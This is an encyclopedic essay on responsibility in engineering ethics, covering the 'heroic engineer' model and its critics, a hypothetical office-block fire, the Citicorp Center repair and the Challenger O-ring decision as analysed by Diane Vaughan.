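# The heroic engineer and the spread of responsibility in technical work

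## Engineers, their employers and the meanings of responsibility

Engineering ethics is the branch of applied ethics that deals with what engineers owe to the public, to their employers and clients, and to one another. Responsibility is its central concept and also its most troublesome, because engineers seldom make anything alone. Hundreds of people may help design, build, approve and run an aircraft or a hospital machine, and when such a technology does harm, it is hard to say what can reasonably be asked of one engineer who worked on it.

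Ordinary moral thinking gives engineers limited help. Jing and Doorn (2019) explain in *Engineers' Moral Responsibility* that general ethics tends to start from the acts of individual people, with consequences that follow directly and more or less certainly. In engineering, by contrast, many other people shape the product, a long chain of events can lie between a design decision and an injury, and the effects of a new technology are hard to predict. Writers on engineering ethics have often responded by asking individual engineers for more courage, while their critics look instead at the people, firms and rules around the engineer. Both groups speak of "responsibility" but do not always mean the same thing by it.

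### Employees who belong to a profession

Most engineers work for a salary. In the United States, about 3.46 million people held full-time wage or salary jobs in architecture and engineering occupations in 2025, according to labour statistics from FRED (2026), the data service of the Federal Reserve Bank of St. Louis. The count excludes the self-employed. An employed engineer works to budgets and deadlines that other people set, and the employer usually owns the resulting designs.

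Engineers also belong, at least in name, to a profession. In *Engineering and ethics* (Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy, 1998), the philosopher Michael Davis describes the history of a profession as the history of people in one occupation organising to hold each other to standards beyond those of law, market and ordinary morality. To belong to the engineering profession now, a person needs a certain body of knowledge, normally certified by a degree, and a commitment to use it as the profession's code of ethics directs.

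The National Society of Professional Engineers (NSPE), a US membership body, opens the current version of its code of ethics, dated July 2019, with the duty to "hold paramount the safety, health, and welfare of the public". The American Society of Civil Engineers' *Code of Ethics* has the same priority. But the NSPE code also requires engineers to act for each employer or client as "faithful agents or trustees", and to keep the employer's information confidential unless the law or the code authorises disclosure. When these duties conflict because an engineer's judgment is overruled in circumstances that endanger life or property, the engineer must notify the employer or client and "such other authority as may be appropriate". If the employer insists on plans that break engineering standards, the engineer must notify the proper authorities and withdraw from the project. The engineer has to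 judge which authority is appropriate and how great a danger must be before it counts.

These duties fall only on engineers. Basart and Serra (2011), in *Engineering Ethics Beyond Engineers' Ethics*, observe that the codes address professional engineers, not everyone who takes part in engineering. Davis, in the Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy, similarly compares an engineering code to a legal system, which applies only to those within its jurisdiction. The client, the regulator, the company and a manager with no engineering background who sets the deadline are all outside it. According to NSPE's history of its code, the society's board approved a note on corporations in 1971. Under the note's present wording, the code applies to "real persons" because they perform professional services and make the policies of businesses. An engineer therefore cannot use the company as an excuse, but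 the company itself has no duties under the code.

Until 2001, the same code also forbade engineers to take an active part in strikes, picket lines "or other collective coercive action". For decades, then, an engineer who followed the code could refuse a dangerous instruction but could not join a strike over it.

A code binds even engineers less tightly than its wording suggests. The trade magazine Design World notes that most engineering societies' codes lack the force of law, and that the great majority of practising engineers in the United States have no licence. The main reason they have none is the "industrial exemption" in many state licensing laws, which allows engineers at private firms to practise without one. Musselman, Nelson and Phillips, in *A Primer on Engineering Licensure in the United States*, count fourteen states without such an exemption. NSPE (2014) recommends phasing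 out the exemptions, and wants a licence for every engineer in responsible charge of work that could affect public health or safety.

### A socio-technical network

A socio-technical network consists of the people, organisations, rules and artefacts that together produce and run a technology. Artefacts are included because they perform part of the work. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computing and Moral Responsibility* (2012) describes tasks as distributed among human and technological components, which affect each other differently in different settings. Basart and Serra call the engineer a node in such a network, connected to an employer, suppliers, laws and the client who ordered the work.

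Their example is a building's security system. They remark that everyone who works on it could claim to have made just one piece of hardware or software and not to have been responsible for the whole system.

The owner of an office block hires an integrator, a firm that assembles other firms' products into one system. The integrator buys door controllers from one supplier and a fire-alarm panel from another. The local fire code requires the stairwell doors to unlock when the alarm sounds, so the panel sends the controllers a message that releases the locks. A software engineer at the controller supplier has programmed the controllers to discard any message they don't recognise. The specification required this to stop intruders from opening doors with forged signals. Two years later, the maker of the panel changes the message format in a routine update and mentions the change deep in its release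 notes. The integrator's procedure requires testing the doors after every update, but its test engineer, who has three other sites to finish that week, signs the form without running the test. The following month there is a fire on the sixth floor. The alarm sounds, but the stairwell door stays locked, and a cleaner breathes smoke for four minutes before a guard arrives with a key.

The network here includes the engineers, the guard, the four companies, the fire code and the contracts, and also the panel, the controllers and the locks. Both suppliers can show that their products worked as specified. The failure arose where the products connected, and neither supplier had the job of checking that connection.

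### What "responsible" can mean

The question of who was responsible for the cleaner's injury has several correct answers because "responsible" has several meanings. Davis (2010) distinguishes nine in *Ain't No One Here But Us Social Forces*. Five matter most in disputes about engineering: cause, fault, role or task, accountability and liability.

In the weakest sense of the word, being responsible for something means having caused it. Davis's example is Hurricane Katrina, which was responsible for the flooding of New Orleans. In this sense, the panel's new message format and the program that discarded the message were both responsible for the locked door. This kind of responsibility does not imply blame, since a storm can have it too.

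A person is at fault for harm if he or she caused it by acting carelessly or otherwise worse than he or she should have. The test engineer signed for a test that she had not run, and that test would have revealed the problem. The software engineer also contributed to the outcome, but he followed a specification that had a sensible purpose, so whether he was at fault depends on whether a careful engineer would have questioned it. Davis also lists a favourable counterpart to fault, in which a person deserves credit for a good outcome, as the guard does for getting the cleaner out.

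Roles and tasks, by contrast, exist before anything goes wrong. Davis distinguishes the office that puts someone in charge from the tasks a person is supposed to do. The integrator's project manager held the office, and testing after updates was the test engineer's task. In *Responsibility and Creativity in Engineering*, the philosopher Whitbeck follows her colleague John Ladd in calling such duties "official responsibility" and notes that one person can transfer them completely to another. If the test engineer had handed the building over to a colleague, the duty to test would have passed to that colleague.

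Whitbeck, however, thinks that engineers have a professional duty to draw attention to safety problems, whatever their job descriptions include. Suppose a second programmer at the controller supplier, who had no task connected with the program, had noticed what it did with unfamiliar messages. On Whitbeck's view, she should have spoken up. Davis has a separate entry in his list for the responsibility that comes with power, including the power that skill or knowledge gives. His remaining sense is that of "a responsible person", meaning someone competent and trustworthy.

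Accountability is the duty to explain and answer for what happened, whether or not one was at fault. The software engineer must explain why the program discarded the message, even if his reasons turn out to be good. Whitbeck adds that a person who is accountable in this sense is always accountable to somebody, as a chief executive is to a board. In the example, the software engineer answers to his employer, the employer to the integrator and the integrator to the owner of the building, but none of them answers to the cleaner.

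Liability is the duty to bear a consequence, such as blame, compensation, punishment or repair. It often accompanies fault but does not have to. Davis points to three legal arrangements that separate the two. Under strict liability, a party pays because it caused the harm, even if it was not at fault. The maker of the panel might have to pay on this basis. Under vicarious liability, one party answers for another's fault, so the integrator could owe the cleaner compensation for its test engineer's negligence. Under surety liability, the duty comes from a contract, so a guarantor who had no contact with the building might have to cover the loss. Some consequences are not financial. Somebody has to apologise to the cleaner, and somebody has to correct the controllers in every other building that uses them.

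Distinguishing these senses of responsibility narrows the dispute about complex technology. Davis observes that neither technology nor organisation threatens responsibility as cause, office or task, because engineers still cause things and hold jobs however large the system becomes. People who argue that a system is too complicated for anyone to be responsible mean liability or accountability.

### Looking back and looking forward

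Backward-looking responsibility means answering for a past outcome, while forward-looking responsibility is a duty to bring about or prevent a future one. After the fire, the test engineer had a backward-looking responsibility for the form she had signed. Before the fire, she had a forward-looking responsibility to make sure the doors would open, and she has the same responsibility for the next building on her list.

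Davis instead counts accountability and liability as forward-looking senses of responsibility, because the explanation or payment is still to come. He thinks that people who speak of "backward-looking liability" have confused liability with causation. His point about timing is fair, but people more commonly classify a duty by the event that gives rise to it, which makes explaining or paying for a past accident backward-looking.

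According to Jing and Doorn, engineering ethics focused until the late 1990s on whom to hold responsible for past failures and disasters. Critics found this too narrow because it gave little idea of what good engineering requires when nothing has gone wrong. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Philosophy of Technology* names Ladd, Davis and Doorn among those who have argued, in different ways, that a notion of responsibility focused less on blame and more on the future suits engineering better.

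It is harder to fulfil a forward-looking responsibility than to obey a rule. Whitbeck explains that engineers with a responsibility must work out how to achieve an end, such as public safety, whereas a rule specifies an act, such as not taking bribes. She shows how much broader the goal of safety has become by noting that designers now have to consider whether a product will be safe in its intended use, in a likely accident, under common misuse, after the kind of careless maintenance that its design makes likely, and alongside other technologies.

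Her example for the last question is a hospital patient who had survived a heart attack. An electrocardiograph on his chest was plugged into one wall, and a pressure catheter inside his heart was plugged into the opposite wall. When a janitor in the next room plugged in a vacuum cleaner that had a near short circuit, current flowed in the ground wire and killed the patient. The death showed that medical devices needed a standard for electrical isolation. The office building had the same type of problem, and a software engineer who took the forward-looking duty seriously would have asked what his program would do when somebody else's product changed.

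### Four conditions for blame

Blame is the form of liability that people argue about most, and philosophers usually set four conditions for it.

- **Causal contribution.** The person's conduct helped to bring about the outcome.
- **Competence.** The person was capable of rational choice. People excuse very young children on this ground.
- **Freedom to do otherwise.** The person had a real alternative and did not act under compulsion.
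- **Knowledge.** The person knew what might happen, or should have known.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's article on computing lists only three conditions, omitting competence, and describes them as common to most analyses of moral responsibility. Davis, who defends the responsibility of individual engineers, treats all four as considerations that strengthen a case for blame rather than as strict requirements.

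Everyone in the office-block case was competent, so their responsibility depends on the other three conditions. The software engineer contributed to the outcome and could have written the program differently, but he did not know about an update that another company would issue two years later. Engineers at the panel's maker knew about the new format, though perhaps not that these controllers depended on the old one. The project manager had arranged the week in which the test engineer had four sites to finish, but did not know that she had skipped a test. The test engineer comes closest to meeting all the conditions, because she knew that she had not run the test and what it was for. Her defence would concern freedom. She could have refused to sign, but the site would have been late and she would have had to talk to her manager about it.

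She is easy to blame only because the integrator had a written procedure and she broke it. If the integrator had never required a test after updates, the cleaner would have suffered the same injury, but there might be no one person who met every condition. Philosophers use the term "the problem of many hands" for cases where it is reasonable to hold the collective responsible for the outcome, but not any individual in it.

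## The heroic engineer as a model of ethical conduct

When many people contribute to a disaster, there may be no one who has to answer for it. One response is to train engineers so strong in character that at least one will speak up, whatever their organisation does. The heroic engineer model is the view that ethical engineering depends on self-reliant individuals with the courage to act alone against pressure. Basart and Serra see searching for such people as one of two possible reactions to blurred responsibility. They prefer the other, which is to revise the idea of responsibility.

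### From tamer of nature to moral example

National Academies Press' *Engineers and Engineering in the Cultural Context* traces the phrase "heroic engineer" to the American view of engineers as agents of progress, who built the country's dams, bridges and cities. The phrase then had little to do with ethics. The hero was the "rugged tamer of the wilderness, in his mackinaw and laced boots". He struggled against rivers and mountains and had no need to defy his employer, who also wanted the bridge built. The British never admired engineers as much and tended to class them with mechanics and other tradesmen. The image lost some of its appeal in the United States as people came to distrust technology and fear its consequences.

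Taft Broome, a professor of civil engineering at Howard University, and Jeffrey Peirce gave the heroic engineer a moral purpose in "The Heroic Engineer", a 1997 article in the *Journal of Engineering Education*. They began by arguing, from studies of American education, that many young adults were immature and self-centred, and that this endangered democracy. They wanted universities to develop engineering students' characters by promoting the heroic engineer, a self-reliant person ready to face danger for others.

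Broome took much of his idea of a hero from Joseph Campbell, a scholar of comparative mythology. He explained Campbell's pattern in a 2006 lecture published by MIT OpenCourseWare. The hero is reluctant to answer a call, but goes because someone else will suffer otherwise. He leaves familiar surroundings, kills a monster and brings back something valuable, which he shares with everyone. Broome interpreted the monsters as parts of the unconscious mind. He asked his students to imagine choosing between pitching for an important contract and flying to a badly injured child, a story in which the monster is ambition.

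These heroes did not have to be famous. One of Broome's was his uncle Roy, who went to Oberlin for a degree after the parents in the family died, then came home to help the others get out instead of taking a big job. According to the course description on MIT OpenCourseWare, each student had to choose an ancestor or mythic hero, put that person in place of someone in a historical engineering case, compare the two versions and recommend what to do.

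### "The Concrete Sumo"

Broome had used the same method on his own first day as an engineer, as he recounted in *Science and Engineering Ethics* in 1999. The superintendent and the project manager had left the construction site without giving him instructions or an emergency number. A fleet of trucks was waiting with concrete that was starting to set. One angry driver, so large that Broome called him the sumo, wanted to know where to pour it.

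Broome went into a portable toilet to think and imagined advice from three people. His uncle Tubby told him that no court would blame him for letting the driver dump the concrete in the entrance way. John Roebling, the designer of the Brooklyn Bridge, declared that engineers sacrifice everything for their responsibilities to engineering. Uncle Roy said that the job was as much Broome's as anyone's, so he had a duty to move it along or resign. Broome came out in what he called a "do-or-die" mood, looked around, saw the day's plans and gave the order to "pour that elevator ..." It was the right decision. He did not tell his employers about his panic until he resigned years later.

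Broome drew a general theory from the episode. At a public seminar in 2006, also on MIT OpenCourseWare, he said the situation was typical of those engineers face because it was urgent, unfamiliar and potentially lethal. An engineer in that position has no time to work through an ethical theory. Broome advised imagining an admired person in the same position and doing what that person would do. The person need not always do the right thing, but should be someone others tend to forgive. He compared the idea to a deliberate foul in basketball, where a player breaks a rule at a useful moment and accepts the penalty. He believed he would have got his job back even if the pour had gone wrong.

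Titus, Zoltowski and Oakes severely criticize the story in *Current Problems in Engineering Ethics*. Under the civil engineers' code, engineers should work only in their areas of competence, and they argue that a graduate who had arrived that morning, with no practical experience and no briefing, was not competent to give the driver any instructions. They also doubt that the decision was so urgent, since Broome could have taken a few moments to consult the code or another person, even if the wait annoyed the driver. They object, too, that he concealed the episode from his employers. They think the story is structured like a tragedy, in which a proud man makes a serious mistake.

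The objection about competence is weaker than it looks, since Broome checked the day's plans and was choosing where to pour, not designing a foundation. His secrecy is harder to defend, because his theory relies on colleagues to understand and forgive, which they could not do without knowing what he had done.

Titus and colleagues also leave much of Broome's picture intact. Their ideal engineer still decides alone, as Broome did in the toilet, but turns to a code and some ethical theories instead of two uncles and a bridge designer. One commentator who replied to Broome in the journal asked why he was alone at all, and blamed the superintendent and the project manager for recklessly deserting their responsibilities. Broome's 2006 lecture complicates that charge, because he described his first day as a test and remarked that "they couldn't tell me, oh, we got that covered in case you mess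 up". If his superiors did have a fallback, he was in less danger than he thought, and the courage he remembered was partly a result of how they ran the site.

### What the model assumes

Individual courage can solve an ethical problem only if four conditions hold. The problem must be visible at the time, and one person must be able to recognise it from their position. That person must also be able to change the outcome by refusing, reporting or giving an order. Finally, acting must require a sacrifice, such as the loss of a job, that the engineer is willing to make.

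Very little of this applies to the software engineer in the office-block fire. The danger arose only after he had finished his work, so he had nothing to be brave about. The test engineer fits the model better, because she knew what she was doing and could have refused to sign. Roger Boisjoly, an engineer, recognised the danger of launching the space shuttle Challenger and argued against it, but could not prevent the launch.

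### Alpern and Florman on sacrifice

In a 1983 dispute over how much personal sacrifice engineers must accept, the philosopher Kenneth Alpern argued in "Moral Responsibility for Engineers" that they must be ready to accept more than most people. He based this on everyone's duty to take care not to contribute to serious harm to others, rather than on a professional code. The more harm a person could do, or the more critical their part in it, he reasoned, the more care they have to take. Engineers are often in a position to contribute to great harm, so this ordinary duty requires unusual care from them. By this reasoning, someone who would never risk a promotion to prevent an injury should look for work in which mistakes matter less.

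Samuel Florman, a civil engineer and author, thought it unwise for society to depend on engineers' consciences. Conscientious engineers disagree about nuclear power, weapons and how much safety is worth paying for. If each acted on private convictions, the results would be erratic, and unelected engineers would be settling public questions. Florman wanted legislators and regulators to set the standards, with technical help from engineers. He thought engineers' main moral duty was to do their work competently and conscientiously.

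The two positions conflict less than they seem to. Alpern was concerned with what an engineer must do on discovering a danger, and Florman with who should decide how much danger is acceptable. Regulators cannot set a limit for a hazard they have never heard of, so Florman's system still needs some engineers of the kind Alpern described to tell them about it.

### The Citicorp Center repair

William LeMessurier, the structural engineer of the Citicorp Center in New York, became a favourite example of the heroic engineer after the journalist Joe Morgenstern made his story public in *The New Yorker* in 1995. The 59-storey tower, completed in 1977, stands on four tall columns, one at the middle of each side instead of at the corners, because a church occupied one corner of the site. In 1978, after a question from a student, LeMessurier recalculated the effect of winds that hit the building diagonally,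 on two faces at once. The city's building code required calculations only for winds that hit one face squarely. He found that diagonal winds increased the load in some of the tower's braces by 40 per cent. He had also learned that his firm had approved bolted joints for the braces instead of the welded ones he had specified, and diagonal winds increased the load in those bolted joints by 160 per cent.

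Wind pulls a joint apart while the building's weight presses it together, and the bolts have to resist only the difference, so a rise in wind force can increase their load by a much larger percentage. Suppose the wind pulls with 100 units of force and the weight presses with 75, so that the bolts carry 25. If the wind's pull rises by 40 per cent to 140, the weight still provides only 75, and the bolts have to carry 65, which is 160 per cent more than before.

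LeMessurier estimated that if a power cut disabled the tower's damper, a heavy block that reduces swaying, a storm strong enough to bring it down would strike about once every sixteen years. He later said that he had considered keeping silent, and even suicide. Instead he told his insurers and the bank about the danger. From August to October, welders worked at night to fix steel plates over more than 200 joints, while city officials and the Red Cross prepared to evacuate the neighbourhood. LeMessurier had expected to be ruined, but the bank settled for the 2 million dollars his insurers offered, and he became famous for his honesty.

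In 2002 Eugene Kremer, a professor of architecture, questioned whether LeMessurier deserved his status as a model. Kremer criticised the original wind analysis, the handling of the change to bolts, and the misleading public statements that presented the welding as a precaution. People who lived and worked near the tower did not learn of the danger for seventeen years, and neither did other structural engineers, who might have checked their own buildings. The student's identity is also uncertain. Diane Hartley had calculated higher stresses from diagonal winds for her undergraduate thesis at Princeton, and an engineer at LeMessurier's firm had assured her that the building was safe. Another former student, Lee DeCarolis, later came forward as the possible caller.

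In 2019, researchers at the US National Institute of Standards and Technology re-examined the threat from diagonal winds using modern methods. They found that it was smaller than LeMessurier had believed and recommended reassessing whether the original structure had needed the repair.

LeMessurier still acted well on what he knew, at least towards his client. But he headed his own firm and had direct access to the bank's executives. He also could not have repaired anything without their money, the welders and the other engineers who checked his figures. An employee several levels down with the same knowledge would have had far less chance of using it. Hartley, who came close to that position, raised the right question, received a reassuring answer and had no reason to persist.

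### Individualism, masculinity and the classroom

In *Heroes or Sibyls?* (2001), Alison Adam, a scholar of gender and computing, criticized the heroic engineer as too individualistic. Engineers work in teams with specialists from several disciplines, and have to weigh possibilities, interests and resources together. Basart and Serra, who take up her argument, add that an engineer who refuses to listen is dangerous to the project, the employer and the public as well as to himself. Adam also criticized the hero as a masculine figure, descended from the warrior of epic poetry. Basart and Serra suggest cautiously that this may help explain why most engineering students are men.

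Broome would have conceded part of the point about masculinity. In his 2006 lecture he traced heroic stories to early societies in which men with free time and high testosterone hunted other men. One of his students found it hard to see knights as models, because nothing they did was relevant to her decisions, and suggested Gandhi or Martin Luther King instead. Broome answered that the stories work as metaphors and that the hero could be anyone whose life follows the pattern. Jamieson (2023), in *Why We Should Be Using Our Stories and the Hero's Journey*, goes further and recommends such stories for recruiting and keeping a more diverse group of engineering students. Neither the suggestion that heroic stories put women off nor the hope that they will attract a wider group is settled.

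Basart and Serra also connect the hero with Immanuel Kant. As they read him, each person decides alone, by reason, what is right, without needing dialogue. This reading oversimplifies Kant. Titus and colleagues apply his test to the delivery of concrete by asking what would happen if everybody made decisions they were not qualified to make. Mistakes would quickly pile up, so they conclude that Broome should have declined to choose.

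Louis Bucciarelli, an engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, criticised how engineering ethics is taught. In the usual classroom case, one engineer faces a dilemma and students decide what he or she should do. Bucciarelli objected that this leaves out the social side of everyday engineering, in which people with different expertise negotiate over a design that none of them fully understands. Courses also allow so little time for each case that most of the context disappears, and students may then treat the exercise as guessing which answer the teacher wants. They practise choosing between options someone else has identified, although much of the difficulty in a real project is noticing that there is a choice to make.

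### Engineering ethics or engineers' ethics

Basart and Serra think these faults have a common source. They argue that writers on engineering ethics often reduce the subject to engineers' ethics, meaning the conduct of the individual professional, and leave out the rest of the network. If writers discuss only the engineer's ethics, the engineer has to supply all the ethics, which only a hero could do.

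They write that discipline, courage and tenacity are desirable in any engineer, and that people who risk their careers or their lives in special circumstances deserve admiration. But they object to making heroism a professional requirement. After an accident, they would replace the question "Who is guilty?" with "What has been my contribution to the outcome?"

In the office-block case, this question would reach people whom a search for the guilty party would probably miss. The software engineer could explain the discarded message, and the project manager would have to mention the week he gave one person four sites to finish. The question's weakness is that it relies on people to answer honestly about themselves. Basart and Serra call for dialogue and trust among everyone involved, and admit there is no straightforward way to produce them. Other critics have proposed changes to teaching and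 a "macroethics" concerned with collective decisions about technology.

### The same criticism in computing

Computing acquired its own version of the model in the 2010s. After scandals over disinformation, privacy and biased algorithms, many companies, universities and campaigners concluded that technologists needed more training in ethics. Some proposed an oath like the one doctors take. In 2018 the organisation Data for Democracy helped to write a code for data scientists that included the sentence "It is my responsibility to increase social benefit while minimizing harm".

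In *The Contestation of Tech Ethics*, Green (2021) criticises this approach for "a myopic focus on individual engineers and technology design". It assumes that well-meaning engineers with better methods will produce better technology, but Green argues that individual engineers usually have little power over a company's strategy. Executives can hide the full purpose of the work from them, and engineers who find out and protest often resign or are replaced while the project continues. Even an engineer willing to act heroically may therefore be unable to recognise the problem or change the outcome.

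Green also thinks that talk of design distracts from larger causes of harm, such as business models that depend on collecting personal data. Better design does not help much if the company should not be building the product at all. He grants that improving individual design decisions can help, but credits the most notable improvements to collective action by activists, technology workers, journalists and scholars. Collective action still takes courage, because somebody has to be the first to sign a protest letter, but it lowers the risk for each person who signs and gives the company more reason to listen.

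### Does anyone hold this view?

Critics of the heroic engineer seldom quote anyone who says that individual courage is enough. Broome and Peirce came closest to saying this in 1997, but Broome's later work is further from this view. Its hero makes mistakes and depends on other people's forgiveness, and Broome borrows an idea of good character from the Hausa of Nigeria that rests on the community's judgement. His course at MIT also covered codes of ethics, whistleblowing and institutional values. Alpern asked engineers to be ready for sacrifice, but he need not think that sacrifice is the best way to make technology safe.

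Basart and Serra base their case on the emphasis of well-known textbooks, which centre on the individual engineer, though they say they intend no criticism of these books. By contrast, an article on IEEE-USA InSight, a site of the US branch of the electrical engineers' institute, claims that American engineers have no heroes because their education and their employers value teamwork over individualism. These observations could both be true, since a student may spend most of the week on group projects and still read about individual engineers such as LeMessurier in ethics class.

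The critics are therefore right more about how cases are chosen than about any formal doctrine. Codes address individuals, and teachers choose cases with one main character because such cases are easier to tell and discuss. The NSPE code's former ban on strikes, however, did turn something like the heroic model into a rule. The ban was about labour disputes, but it meant that an engineer who wanted to put pressure on an employer had to do it alone.

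## How a known risk became acceptable before the Challenger launch

Roger Boisjoly is probably the best-known hero in engineering ethics. Murata writes in *From Challenger to Columbia* that almost every textbook in the field tells how Boisjoly tried to stop the launch of the space shuttle Challenger. Murata contrasts the textbook story, in which managers ignore a danger that engineers see, with a later account by the sociologist Diane Vaughan. In her account, engineers and managers had come to accept the danger over years, so on the night before the launch the engineers were arguing against their own earlier judgements.

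### The familiar version

Two solid-fuel boosters helped launch each shuttle. Morton Thiokol built them in segments in Utah, under a contract with NASA's Marshall Space Flight Center in Alabama. Rubber O-rings, just over a quarter of an inch thick, sealed the joints between the segments against the burning gas inside.

On 27 January 1986, forecasters expected a temperature of about 26°F (−3°C) for Challenger's launch in Florida the next morning. In a teleconference that evening, Thiokol's engineers advised NASA not to launch until the O-rings reached 53°F (12°C), the lowest O-ring temperature on any earlier flight. George Hardy, a senior engineer at Marshall, said he was "appalled" by the advice. Lawrence Mulloy, who managed the booster project there, reportedly asked whether Thiokol wanted him to wait until April. When Thiokol's staff then talked privately, Jerald Mason, a senior vice president,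 told Robert Lund, the vice president for engineering, to take off his engineering hat and put on his "management hat". Lund, who had presented the advice against launching, reversed it. Challenger broke apart 73 seconds after lift-off, and all seven people on board died.

The Presidential Commission that investigated the accident concluded that Thiokol's managers had reversed their advice at Marshall's urging, and against the views of their engineers, to accommodate a major customer. According to *Power to Explore*, NASA's history of the Marshall center, the commission also concluded that managers knew, or should have known, that the joints were hazardous. In 1988 the American Association for the Advancement of Science gave Boisjoly an award for his efforts to avert the disaster. An Online Ethics Center case study mentions the award and praises him for consistently acting ethically, often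 at the risk of his job. Mason's remark about hats is still famous, and The Public's Radio used it as a heading in *40 years after Challenger* (2026).

### Five years of damaged seals

Vaughan began with much the same view. She wanted to study an organisation that had broken its own rules, and NASA seemed to be one, as she recalled in Columbia Magazine's *How the Challenger Disaster Became a Case Study* (2025). But when she read the Commission's records in the National Archives, she concluded that its members had not understood the language NASA's managers used, and so had misread how the managers made decisions. In her 1996 book *The Challenger Launch Decision*, she called what she found the "normalisation of deviance", in which a group gradually comes to treat signs of danger as acceptable.

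Engineers find a sign of damage, work out a technical explanation and make a fix. When the next flight succeeds, it becomes a precedent for accepting similar damage, and the cycle repeats. The test engineer in the office-block case would have had this kind of precedent if she had skipped earlier tests and the doors had always opened.

The Presidential Commission reconstructed the history of the O-rings flight by flight. The designers had expected the joints sealed by the O-rings to tighten when the motor fired, but a 1977 test showed that they opened by up to 0.052 inches. Each joint had a second O-ring as a backup, but it could lose contact with the metal as the joint opened. Leon Ray, an engineer at Marshall, reported that leaving the design unchanged was "unacceptable". Thiokol doubted that the movement would cause significant problems, and NASA eventually accepted the joint with larger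 O-rings and thicker shims.

In November 1981, on the second shuttle flight, hot gas burned 0.053 inches into one of the rings. Neither NASA nor Thiokol had expected gas to touch them. Thiokol attributed the damage to a narrow jet of gas passing through small holes in the protective putty. Its engineers calculated that such a jet could remove at most 0.090 inches of rubber, and they found in the laboratory that a ring with 0.095 inches missing still sealed. They also changed the putty. By the time similar damage appeared in February 1984, the engineers could predict it. The damage was within the calculated limit, and Marshall concluded in its problem report that it was no reason to hold back later launches.

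One of the fixes made the damage more common. Before each flight, technicians pumped air between the two rings to check for leaks. They raised the pressure to 200 pounds per square inch because at lower pressures the putty could hide a faulty seal, but the higher pressure also made more holes in the putty. Only one of the first nine flights had damage in the joints between segments, compared with more than half of the flights after the change. Engineers at both organisations knew about this side effect and accepted it to get a reliable leak test.

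In January 1985 a shuttle took off with its booster joints at 53°F. For the first time, gas got past the main O-ring in a joint between segments and turned the grease behind it black. Thiokol reported that cold had made this more likely, but judged the condition "not desirable but ... acceptable", partly because it believed the second ring would hold. Yet since December 1982, NASA had classified the joint on its official list of critical parts as having no dependable backup.

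Three months later, the main ring in a different joint, at the booster's nozzle, never sealed. It lost 0.171 inches, nearly twice the supposed maximum, and gas reached the backup. Mulloy imposed a "launch constraint", which required engineers to resolve the problem or justify flying before each launch. He then waived it for every later flight, including Challenger's. The explanation this time was that a low-pressure leak test had missed a bad seal, and the fix was to test the nozzle joint at 200 pounds as well. Sally Ride, an astronaut on the Commission, later suggested to Mulloy that the calculation's failure for the nozzle should have made him doubt it for the other joints.

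### Culture and secrecy

Vaughan uses three linked ideas to explain why the cycle continued. The first is the *production of culture*. Through their tests and reports, the engineers who worked on the joint created a shared understanding of how much damage was normal. Some such judgement was unavoidable. Larry Wear, who managed the rocket motor office at Marshall, said that all seals leak to some degree, so somebody has to decide how much leakage is acceptable.

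The engineers worked within a *culture of production*, a wider set of expectations about schedules, budgets and contracts. Under these expectations, continuing to fly while they studied a problem looked like ordinary engineering. There were also technical reasons for patience. In *Engineering Practice and Engineering Ethics*, which applies Vaughan's findings to teaching, Lynch and Kline (2000) point out that a major redesign can replace a known fault with an unknown one.

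*Structural secrecy* means that the way an organisation divides its work keeps information from people who need it, even if nobody means to hide anything. Marshall did not classify the burned rings as an anomaly, so no anomaly reports about them went to Arnold Aldrich, who ran the shuttle programme from Houston. When Marshall ordered new casings to test an improved joint, the money did not pass through Aldrich's office either. John Young, the head of the astronaut office, called the part "the secret seal".

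The Commission interpreted some of the same facts less kindly and was troubled by what it saw as a tendency among Marshall's managers to contain serious problems instead of reporting them. Mulloy testified that his project could settle the O-ring dispute itself because launching would break none of the formal launch criteria. Aldrich, who ranked above Mulloy, thought the programme's rules clearly required critical problems to go up to him. Vaughan concluded that apparent violations at NASA were in fact consistent with its rules, but Aldrich's view conflicts with hers on this point.

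### Thirty-four people on the telephone

The final teleconference had 34 participants, 16 from NASA and 18 from Thiokol. The Presidential Commission was surprised that nobody had invited a safety representative. Wear pointed out that everyone on the call had trained and worked as an engineer, although the familiar account divides them into engineers and managers. The managers gave technical reasons for questioning the advice not to launch.

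Boisjoly argued that cold made the rubber hard, so that sealing the joint would be like pushing a brick rather than a sponge into a crack. The main ring would take longer to move into place, and by then the joint might have opened too far for the backup ring to work. In a bench test the year before, a ring at 100°F had stayed in contact with metal plates as they moved apart. At 75°F it lost contact for 2.4 seconds, and at 50°F it had not regained contact when the engineers stopped the test after ten minutes.

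Someone on the call objected that gas had also leaked past the rings the previous October, on one of the warmest launches, at 75°F. That leak was the second most serious of its kind. Boisjoly replied that the cold flight had left far more soot, and blacker soot. NASA's people asked him to quantify his concern, but he had no numbers and could say only that the conditions were "away from goodness in the current data base". Vaughan found that NASA's engineers would have heard this as an emotional argument.

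Allan McDonald, Thiokol's senior representative at the launch site, mentioned that cold affected the main ring more than the backup. Hardy took this as support for launching, since the backup would be in position to seal. According to Lynch and Kline, McDonald meant only that the others should consider this difference when they worked out the lowest safe temperature. He kept arguing for a delay while his colleagues in Utah conferred, and said he would not want to explain a launch in such cold to a board of inquiry.

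Thiokol had asked for five minutes but took about thirty. Arnold Thompson, another engineer, sketched the joint on a pad and showed it to the managers, and Boisjoly showed them photographs of the soot. Both men stopped when they felt nobody was listening. Mason then said the company had to make a management decision, and made his remark about hats. Larry Sayer, Thiokol's director of engineering and design, remembered Lund turning to the people who had prepared the data, apparently looking for help, "and no one said anything".

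Vaughan, like Lynch and Kline, sees a "management decision" as the usual way to settle disagreements among engineers. In their view, Mason was asking Lund for a judgement because the analysis had not produced an answer. Joe Kilminster, who ran Thiokol's booster programme, said the engineers in the room had seemed divided. Boisjoly insisted that no engineer had spoken in favour of launching. Both could have been telling the truth, since the managers may have taken silence for disagreement with Boisjoly. When the call resumed and Kilminster recommended a launch, a NASA manager asked whether anyone objected, and again no one answered.

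Lund later testified that he felt he had to prove the booster would fail, whereas Thiokol normally had to prove it was ready. Vaughan attributes this to NASA's practice of questioning every recommendation from a contractor. Thiokol had previously recommended launching, so the questions had tested its case that launching was safe. This time it recommended waiting, and the same kind of questioning felt like a reversal. Warnings were also common. Hans Mark, a former deputy administrator of NASA, recalled that some engineers had opposed each of the twelve launches he had helped decide on.

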